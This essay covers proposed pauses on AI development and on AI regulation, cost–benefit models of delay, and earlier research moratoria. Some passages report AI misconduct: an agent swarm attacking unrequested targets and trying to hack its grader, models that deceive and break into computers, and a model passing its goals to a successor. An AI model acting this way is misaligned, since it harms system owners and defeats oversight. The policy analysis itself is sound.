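# Moratoria on AI development and on AI regulation

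## What an AI moratorium is and who has been asked to stop

A moratorium is a temporary stop to an activity, lasting until a set date or until a set condition is met. In AI policy, people have asked this of both AI developers and the public authorities that regulate them. Some want the companies that build the most capable AI systems to pause development for a while (a developer pause) so that safety research and law can catch up. Others want public authorities to refrain from making, applying or enforcing AI rules for a number of years (a regulatory pause) so that companies can build without them.

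A moratorium has an end written into it, either a date on which it expires or a condition that triggers a review once met. A ban has no such end and stays in force until a new decision lifts it. A moratorium can amount to a ban in practice if nobody can meet its exit condition.

A licensing rule keeps an activity legal for anyone who first gets permission. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the best-known call for a developer pause, proposed such a rule in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). Developers would get a licence to deploy a powerful system only after proving it safe, secure and ethical. A careful company could then go ahead while a careless one waited, whereas a moratorium would stop both. Licensing can still cause delay, and some supporters want it to. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, told Albergotti (2023),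 in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that safety standards like those for new drugs would lead to pauses because companies would have to wait until they could meet them.

Pacing means slowing the advance of AI capabilities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align them (make them pursue the goals people intend) and add safeguards, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

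### The technical terms

Most proposals for a developer pause target frontier models, the AI models whose general capabilities are at or near the highest of their time. Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of text and other data well. They then refine it for particular tasks or kinds of behaviour, which is called post-training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains in capability increasingly come from work after pretraining, including letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer, although bigger pretraining runs still help. A moratorium on new pretraining runs alone would therefore still allow a good deal of progress.

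Training compute is the total calculation used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication. Outsiders can estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and its training data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 trillion trillion operations.

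A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. It is practical because a developer can work out the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of California's law on frontier AI, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

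Fixed thresholds become outdated, though. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10²⁶ operations was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025. The group has identified 33 public models above the lower threshold of 10²⁵, which GPT-4 had already passed in 2023. California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

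The last term, recursive self-improvement, refers to AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the full version as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic does not think it has reached that point, but as of May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. If AI systems did reach that point, the supply of computing power would determine the speed of progress, the number of human researchers would matter much less, and anyone hoping to halt development would have less time to do so.

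### The 2023 open letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

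The letter argued that labs were racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could understand, predict or reliably control. It also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit the growth of compute. The letter said that this point had come.

Labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would meanwhile work with policymakers to establish regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that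 the request did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market, and concerned "a very small pool of actors".

Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when the Institute asked them to sign. Prominent signatories included Bengio, Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist John Hopfield. A few worked at AI companies, including Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, and three research scientists at DeepMind. Because the letter leaked before its planned release, pranksters were able to add some false signatures, which the Institute then had to remove. The Institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May and more than 30,000 by September.

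Hardly any of the early signatories seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to 143 of them, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had signed with much hope that training would stop. They wanted attention from regulators and the public, and some hoped to give developers an excuse for caution. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but Musk and Tegmark, two of the best-known signatories, took the same view. Musk told a Paris conference in June, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" (Fortune, 2023). Tegmark told Albergotti much the same in September, and said his main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down.

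The labs did not pause in response to the March 2023 open letter. In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained at MIT that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. In May Google (2023) announced that its next model, Gemini, was "still in training". That month Altman signed a public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which did not call for a pause. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, compared it with the March letter. Musk launched xAI in July, less than four months after signing the March letter (Fortune, 2023). Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI* (2023) reported that Meta released a string of AI models and features during this period. No government ordered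 the moratorium that the letter had named as a fallback. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, concluded in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that "a pause never materialized" and that the race had if anything intensified.

The letter was followed by more change in politics than in AI training. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited it with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI, and listed what came after: voluntary safety commitments that the White House drew from technology companies, faster work on regulation from Europe to China, and a British plan for a global summit. A year after the letter, Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) added a US executive order on sharing safety test results, a declaration that 28 countries signed at that summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. It is hard to say how much of this the letter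 caused, because the EU already had a draft law and ChatGPT had brought the subject to public attention months earlier. The letter may also have had a downside. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the developer Inflection AI, told Axios that the drafters had lost credibility with the AI developers whose cooperation they would need.

### From developers to states and back to developers

Two years later, American states were asked to stop regulating AI. In May 2025, a committee of the US House of Representatives published a text that would have barred states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. Zweifel-Keegan's *Policy analysis* examines that text. In July 2025, the Trump administration also used its AI Action Plan to tell federal agencies to limit AI-related funding for states whose regulation might make the money less effective, as described in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier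 AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

By 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking for ways to slow their own field. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, as well as Amodei, who published his own three-step plan in September. The employees want the option of slowing down to exist, and Amodei wants companies to keep training under limits, so neither document calls for a moratorium. Still, these are the people who would have to carry out a slowdown, and hardly any of them had signed in 2023.

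### Five questions for any moratorium

Whether a moratorium binds developers or regulators, whoever designs or judges it needs answers to the same five questions:

1. What stops?
2. Whom does the stop bind?
3. How would anyone see a breach, and what would follow?
4. What is the time for?
5. What ends the stop?

Anthropic similarly holds that, for a pause to be credible, its terms must settle what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The 2023 letter is a useful first case because it addresses some of these points carefully and omits others.

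The proposed pause covered training of models "more powerful than GPT-4", but nobody could measure a model's power before it existed. Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute suggested using training compute as a stand-in, but it named no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's. Altman's complaint about missing nuance was fair to that extent. The decision to target training rather than release was sounder. Epoch AI estimates that the largest first-generation Gemini model used 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice its figure for GPT-4, though it rates both estimates as low-precision. Google presented that model on 6 December 2023, according to Epoch's data table *Compute-intensive models*, well after the proposed six months had ended, so a freeze on releases during that period would not have affected it.

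The letter asked "all AI labs" to pause, but it was not binding. No head of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic appears among its prominent signatories. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed it, told Struckman and Kupiec that a pause was unlikely, partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. The Institute argued that a public commitment by every lab would relieve the competitive pressure. That is plausible once all of them have committed, but it gives no lab a reason to commit first. The letter's fallback was government action, but it did not specify which governments should act or under what legal powers.

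The pause was supposed to be verifiable, yet the text provided for no inspectors, no duty to report and no penalty for breaches. That spring, the public learned about training runs from the companies themselves. Outsiders had to trust Altman's assurance about GPT-5, and Google faced no consequence for mentioning Gemini's training in a keynote.

The letter was most specific about how to use the time, and its list of tasks was far too long for six months. The Future of Life Institute conceded that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but that length was too short for the pause's stated purpose. Amodei objects instead that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

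The letter's "at least 6 months" sets a minimum length for the stop but no end date. Elsewhere, the letter said developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. That reads like a condition for ending the stop, but the letter did not connect it to the six months or appoint anyone to decide when it was met. A lab that had stopped in March could have argued in September that it was free to resume, and a signatory could have cited the same text to disagree.

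## Deciding whether a delay would reduce the risk

The 2023 letter listed many tasks for a six-month pause but did not estimate how much they would reduce the danger. A delay makes a catastrophe less likely only if people use it to learn something that makes later systems safer and that gain exceeds any danger the delay adds. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has written this trade-off as a formula. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies it to a single developer, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends it to two countries considering a joint pause.

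### State hazard, step hazard and safety knowledge

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened already. Hazards add up over time, so at 1% a month, the cumulative hazard after a year is 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use. Such a system could act against its developers' intentions on any day, so the total danger grows the longer it is in use. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how much capability rises, and Gan assumes that a given rise is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year.

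Safety knowledge reduces both. It is the stock of methods for aligning models, seeing inside them and testing them, and Gan assumes that what researchers learn from today's models goes on protecting people from stronger ones. The monthly hazard, λ, is then:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model, and v is how fast F is rising. The term h(F) is the state hazard, k(F) is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is safety knowledge. The hazard is the danger of the current model plus the danger of the current advance, scaled down according to how much researchers know about safety. Every 0.69 added to S halves the hazard.

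During a pause v is zero, so the step hazard disappears, but the state hazard of the existing model continues. A developer that merely slows down still takes the same steps and spends more months with a dangerous model at each level of capability. If S did not rise in the meantime, slowing down would increase the total risk.

### A year of delay in numbers

Gan's example takes its figures from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a forecasting group. The scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group supposed that a rule capping each company's risk, as judged by outside assessors, could lower that chance to around 40%.

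Gan reinterprets that rule as a 12-month delay at the start of the period and works out how productive safety research would have to be to give the same 40%. The delay also holds the compute clock fixed, meaning that the developer restarts with exactly as much computing power as it had when it stopped. The arithmetic goes as follows:

1. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.
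2. Each month of safety research adds 0.086 to S. After 12 months S has risen by 1.03, which multiplies all later hazard by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36.
3. The hazard of the remaining 18 months therefore falls from 1.386 to 0.493.
4. The wait itself adds only 0.018, because the model in use at that stage is not yet very dangerous.
5. The new total is 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40%.

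These figures are all assumed inputs to a scenario, not estimates. The AI Futures Project offered its percentages "for the sake of example". Gan then chose 0.086 because it produces the 40%, so the example is not evidence that a year of research would achieve such a drop. Nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

The starting figure is just as open to dispute. Gan points to a group of forecasters who put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and to surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. The same formula gives these risks after a 12-month delay, depending on the starting risk and on how productive safety research turns out to be:

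| Productivity of safety research | Risk after the delay, starting from 75% | Risk after the delay, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice what Gan assumes | 17% | 4% |
| As Gan assumes | 40% | 10% |
| Half what Gan assumes | 57% | 16% |
| Zero | 76% | 25% |

The relative benefit of the delay is similar in both columns. People who think catastrophe is fairly unlikely can still favour a delay, but even those who think it is very likely have no reason to want one unless safety research works.

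### Overhang

In practice, chip factories would keep running during a pause in training. Gan assumes that a developer's computing power doubles every six months, and so quadruples in a year, and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A developer that paused for a year would therefore resume work at about twice its earlier speed. The capacity that builds up during a pause and speeds progress afterward is called the overhang. By Gan's equations, a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period would postpone its end by only about five months, because the developer would then do the period's 18 months of research in about 11 months.

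Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that gradual progress lets developers find and fix faults in fairly simple systems, whereas a pause followed by a burst of progress would suddenly present them with a system far more powerful than any they had seen. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023), which summarizes that year's debate, also describes the worries that a country or company would use up its lead by pausing, and that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

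David Manheim and others defended a moratorium in reply, arguing among other things that a pause could serve as a stop-gap while governments agreed on stronger international regulation. Nora Belrose, who had argued against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), answered that a global pause was highly unlikely. Belrose added that calling a pause a stop-gap did not mean that anything would follow it, so its supporters had to say whether a pause with nothing after it would still be better than no pause. That is a fair demand, and the value of such a pause would depend entirely on what researchers had learned during it.

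In Gan's model, overhang can make a pause reduce risk even if safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start then changes only the speed of the restart, yet it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The pause adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits, but removes 0.201 afterwards because the developer moves through the later stages faster and spends less time with each dangerous model. Pauses that begin after month 12.8 increase the risk, because by then the model in use during the wait is too dangerous.

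This result depends on assuming that doubling the speed of progress exactly doubles the step hazard per month. If haste makes each step more dangerous, as opponents of a pause believed in 2023, the faster restart could add risk. Gan acknowledges this but has no data to settle it. How serious an objection overhang is to a pause depends on which assumption is right.

A regulator could also limit the overhang by capping the share of computing power that a developer uses for capability research after a pause. After a year's pause, the developer has four times its original computing power, so it needs only 12.5% of it for capability research to advance at its original pace, down from 50%. Holding the developer to that share would prevent the burst and free computing power for safety research or customers. In Gan's scenario, the final risk is 15% if the developer moves its research computing power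 into safety for the first 12 months and then keeps to the old pace. The risk is 20% if a similar pause starts six weeks later and the developer can resume with its full research share.

Companies might also buy fewer chips if they could not train new models on them, which would shrink the overhang. Gan assumes instead that computing power grows at the same rate whatever the rules are. The drop in purchases may be modest, since companies would still want chips to serve customers.

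Two changes since 2023 have opposite effects on the argument. AI systems now do a good part of the work of building their successors, so spare chips can be used for automated research as well as bigger training runs, and an overhang of a given size would speed up development more. On the other hand, several of the 2026 proposals would limit development continuously. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research. Such limits can be loosened gradually, which would avoid a sudden restart.

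### What the extra time is for

In 2023 the strongest doubt about a pause was that alignment research would stagnate without new systems to experiment on. Belrose expected a "winter" in which researchers would come to accept plausible but false theories because they could not refute them. Belrose thought this had happened before, for example with the analogy between AI training and evolution and the idea that AI systems would rigidly maximise a single goal.

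Amodei's objection to the 2023 pause is similar. He compares studying the models of that time, which had little ability to deceive or hack, to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.

By September 2026 Amodei had changed his mind, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the internet. He also thinks that researchers can learn a great deal from models like these, which do misbehave in complicated ways, and that an extra year or two spent on alignment could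 "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

The facts he cites also weaken Belrose's objection. Researchers would still have plenty of evidence during a pause on training new models, because they could study existing ones that deceive, cheat and break into computers. It is harder to say how long that evidence would stay useful. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects safety research on any one system to make very fast progress for some weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and much slower progress after that, because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

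The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time from a delay to come late, when progress is fastest and AI systems are capable enough to help with alignment and governance. Gan tested this idea by starting a 12-month pause at different points in the 18-month scenario. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results never go out of date, the best time to pause is immediately, and this holds even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of what researchers learn also becomes useless over the period, the best start moves to month 9.2. Even then, an immediate pause leaves a final risk of 30% rather than 27%, so starting somewhat too early adds little risk in this scenario.

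Amodei's critics doubt that his extra time would be long enough or well spent. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence, even if AI does much of the research. Because the United States does not lead China by many years, Lifland concludes that a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement. Going by Gan's numbers, both positions could be partly right, since a delay of a year or two might cut a large risk by half or more and still leave a risk that most people would find intolerable.

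Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This is a serious gap, because the value of any delay depends on that claim. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why an AI company should have any say in setting the pace. Karpf points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. This is a reason to let somebody else decide whether a company has used the time well, though it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the risk.

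Even an honest outsider would find it difficult to check whether a company's research counts as safety work. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and companies know far more about their own research than regulators do. It therefore proposes that companies publish nearly all the code and results of their required safety research. A company that slipped capability work into its safety quota would then be paying for research that its competitors could use for free. However, companies might keep their best models and methods out of this research to avoid revealing them, which would make the results less useful.

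### What a delay costs

Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people richer, and a delay would postpone both. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom, a philosopher who has written about the dangers of superintelligence since before 2014, focuses his analysis on the deaths that a delay could cause. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The yearly figure is an upper limit on the deaths that a one-year delay could cause, because even a superintelligent system could not prevent every death at once, and new treatments need clinical trials and time to reach people. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The disease will kill the patient if it isn't treated, but an operation might too, so the sensible course may be to wait a little for a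 better surgeon and then operate.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might expect 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on how long people would live with superintelligence. If they could expect 60 more years instead of 1,400, it falls to 33%.

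Bostrom then lets the launch date vary. In this version of the model, waiting makes AI safer, but people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. The best delay is less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Very fast safety research shortens the delay because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow research shortens it because waiting achieves little. In many scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years before putting it to full use, since researchers learn fastest when they can study the system itself. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, launching soon if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing works better than a fixed delay.

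These calculations count only the interests of people alive today. In an online version of the paper, Bostrom says he had also planned to examine which timing would best protect humanity's long-term survival, but left that out for length. He also recalls that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be right if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely. Readers added that people want things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as a world that does not end, and Bostrom agreed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström (2026) reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent under present circumstances.

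Another problem is that the calculation adds up expected years of life and ignores how they are distributed. The same method would justify killing 97% of people for certain to give the other 3% 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept. The 97% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much risk a government should take. A very long delay would still result in deaths, and anyone who proposes one should be able to say what benefit it would bring.

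Economists have studied the same trade-off in terms of growth. Jones (2024) imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how fast extra income loses its value as people get richer. People who are already comfortable gain little from another doubling of their income and should not risk much to get it. If the AI also reduces death rates, the planner can accept much more risk, because people are then risking their lives for a chance to live longer.

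*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines a different benefit of going slowly, which is that society can learn how harmful a technology is before depending on it. The paper concludes that adoption should be gradual. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Jones's planner already knows the yearly risk, and so learns nothing by waiting. For AI, the assumption that the harm is unknown seems closer to the truth, because estimates of the risk vary so widely.

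*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching an advanced AI system against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. The best time to launch is when the percentage by which safety research reduces the launch risk each year equals the yearly chance of a catastrophe from other causes. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who cared only about their own survival would accept an even higher risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to a handful of developers.

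Gan estimates what customers would lose in the 18-month scenario. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the developer could devote all its computing power to safety for 7.5 months, then resume at the original pace with 40% still on safety. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose about half the value of AI services over the first two years but only 4.1% over five years, because the services return to full strength after the dangerous period. These figures exclude lives saved or lost through medicine.

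### When a delay helps, does nothing or does harm

Gan also derives a test for a single extra month of pause, assuming the developer then resumes its old pace. The month reduces cumulative hazard by m × A − w, where m is the safety knowledge researchers gain in that month, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the present model in use for another month.

A delay reduces the risk when m × A is larger than w. This requires that researchers are learning things that will apply to later models, that most of the danger still lies ahead, and that the present model is fairly safe. All three conditions hold at the start of Gan's scenario, where a one-month delay reduces the total hazard of 1.386 by 0.117, or by 0.255 if the developer moves its research computing power to safety work during the delay. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would instead have companies use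 all their computing power to serve customers during a pause. Researchers would then learn at half the usual speed, so each month of delay would reduce the risk by less.

If researchers learn nothing during a delay and the present model is harmless, the delay postpones the risk without reducing it, and its only other effects are the drawbacks of waiting. The result is similar if a moratorium covers one kind of work and developers get the same gains from another.

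A delay increases the risk when w is the larger term. This is always the case if safety research is useless and the present model is at all dangerous, unless a faster restart makes up for the wait. It can also happen when research works well but the pause comes too late. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and an ordinary pause increases the risk from month 15.9 onward because the model in use is already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer.

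Bostrom lists several harms that the formula leaves out. For example, a pause could come so early that people think it pointless and refuse a later one. An exemption for national security could move AI development into military programmes, and restrictions could drive it to less careful developers or countries. If other developers take over the work, the future hazard no longer depends on the developer that stopped, and its safety research helps only if the others adopt the results.

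The danger of pausing late is easier to deal with, because w depends on which model stays in use. The AI Futures Project argues that if a company catches its model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, the company should slow down and also withdraw that model until the company has good safeguards. Going back to an older, weaker model reduces w at once. A moratorium that might begin late therefore needs to cover both training new models and using the newest existing ones, including inside the companies that made them.

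## Learning from earlier moratoria on research

Gan's calculations assume that developers stop when a pause begins and that somebody can control how they restart. Researchers in other fields have tried both to stop work and to control how it resumes. The 2023 letter listed gain-of-function research and changes to the human germline among the dangerous technologies that society had paused before. Those two pauses and two older ones, on recombinant DNA and nuclear tests, turned out very differently from one another.

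### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and his laboratory were planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus was known to cause tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that another biologist phoned Berg to object and that Berg then postponed the experiment. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made joining DNA much easier, and worried colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards.

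Berg chaired the committee that the Academy set up. Its letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 and asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The eleven signatories admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the deferral to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Those conditions were loose, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, so scientists knew roughly when to expect a decision.

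Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that scientists universally observed the recombinant DNA moratorium, although nobody had the power to enforce it. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for an AI safety institute, credits informal social pressure for this compliance. The committee had also kept its list of restricted experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter calling for the moratorium. A scientist who broke the moratorium would probably have had trouble publishing the result.

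About 150 scientists, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. On the last evening a law professor explained who might be liable if an experiment harmed someone. Grace reports that this scared the participants and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. They voted overwhelmingly for a sentence proposed by the biologist Sydney Brenner: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." The four or five people who opposed the final statement included Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the letter.

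*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed replacing the halt with four levels of containment matched to the estimated risk. The lowest level required lab coats and banned eating at the bench, and the highest required airlocks, showers and treated exhaust air. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria that could hardly multiply outside a laboratory. Some work, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the conference.

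NIH issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the guidelines had more force than the moratorium because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its money. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research, but none passed. NIH eased the rules in January 1979 after experiments with *E. coli* produced no harmful effects, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

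Commercial interest was evident by November 1974, when Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in the middle of the moratorium. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) also describes a later breach of the guidelines at the University of California, San Francisco, during a commercially driven race to clone the insulin gene. Grace found that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, although the National Library of Medicine says that federal agencies compelled them to.

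The research turned out to be fairly safe, so the outcome is weak evidence that the precautions protected anyone. Grace adds that the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists believed, and finds it unclear whether the same people would have shut down much of their field if the danger had looked worse.

The claim that all scientists complied with the moratorium also covers only work that other scientists could see. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates a secret Soviet effort to improve biological weapons through genetic engineering to about 1972. Five Soviet scientists were on the Asilomar participant list, and their spokesman told the meeting that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, later said they had believed "somewhat naively" that every country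 was keeping to the treaty against biological weapons (Jacobsen, 2026, *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*). Nobody in the West would have known if Soviet scientists had broken the moratorium, though none of this proves that they did.

### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, when they began to negotiate a permanent ban in Geneva. Each government could keep designing and building weapons but would not explode them. The arrangement was informal and had no inspectors, no penalties and no agreed condition for ending it.

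The negotiators could not agree on how to verify compliance with a ban. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that the United States demanded inspections, while the Soviet Union wanted the treaty first and verification afterwards. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet government feared that inspectors would spy and might discover that it had vastly exaggerated how many weapons it could deliver. In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the talks collapsed and did not recover during Eisenhower's presidency. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had carried out its first test that February.

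All three governments nevertheless refrained from full-scale tests for nearly three years. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes pressure on both Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume testing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, whether to resume was the dominant question in arms control discussions when Kennedy took office in 1961. Kennedy promised not to resume tests in the air, and to try every diplomatic route before resuming them underground. The Soviet Union resumed first, in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

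The three years of talks had produced no agreement that could replace the moratorium. The new explosions helped bring one about by spreading radioactive fallout, which alarmed the public. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* credits this alarm with forcing the governments back to negotiation. On 5 August 1963 they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

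The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left underground tests legal. Countries could detect an explosion in the air from outside the tester's territory, but at the time they could not easily tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without inspectors. The governments settled their dispute over inspection by banning only the tests that could be detected without it. The treaty stopped most of the fallout, but the arms race continued with underground tests.

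### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017 and after

Gain-of-function experiments give an organism new abilities. The disputed ones make a virus deadlier or better at spreading, usually to learn how a natural strain might start a pandemic. On 17 October 2014, after a series of safety incidents in federal laboratories, the White House announced a pause in new federal funding for some of this work. According to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), the pause was meant to allow deliberation about the risks and benefits.

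The pause covered experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. For projects already under way, the US health department (HHS) said in its guidance that work under government contracts had to stop, but it asked researchers with grants to pause voluntarily. The pause did not bind laboratories that relied on private or foreign money.

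Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said that 21 projects were affected. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, mentions two projects that kept their funds and redirected them to other research within the same awards.

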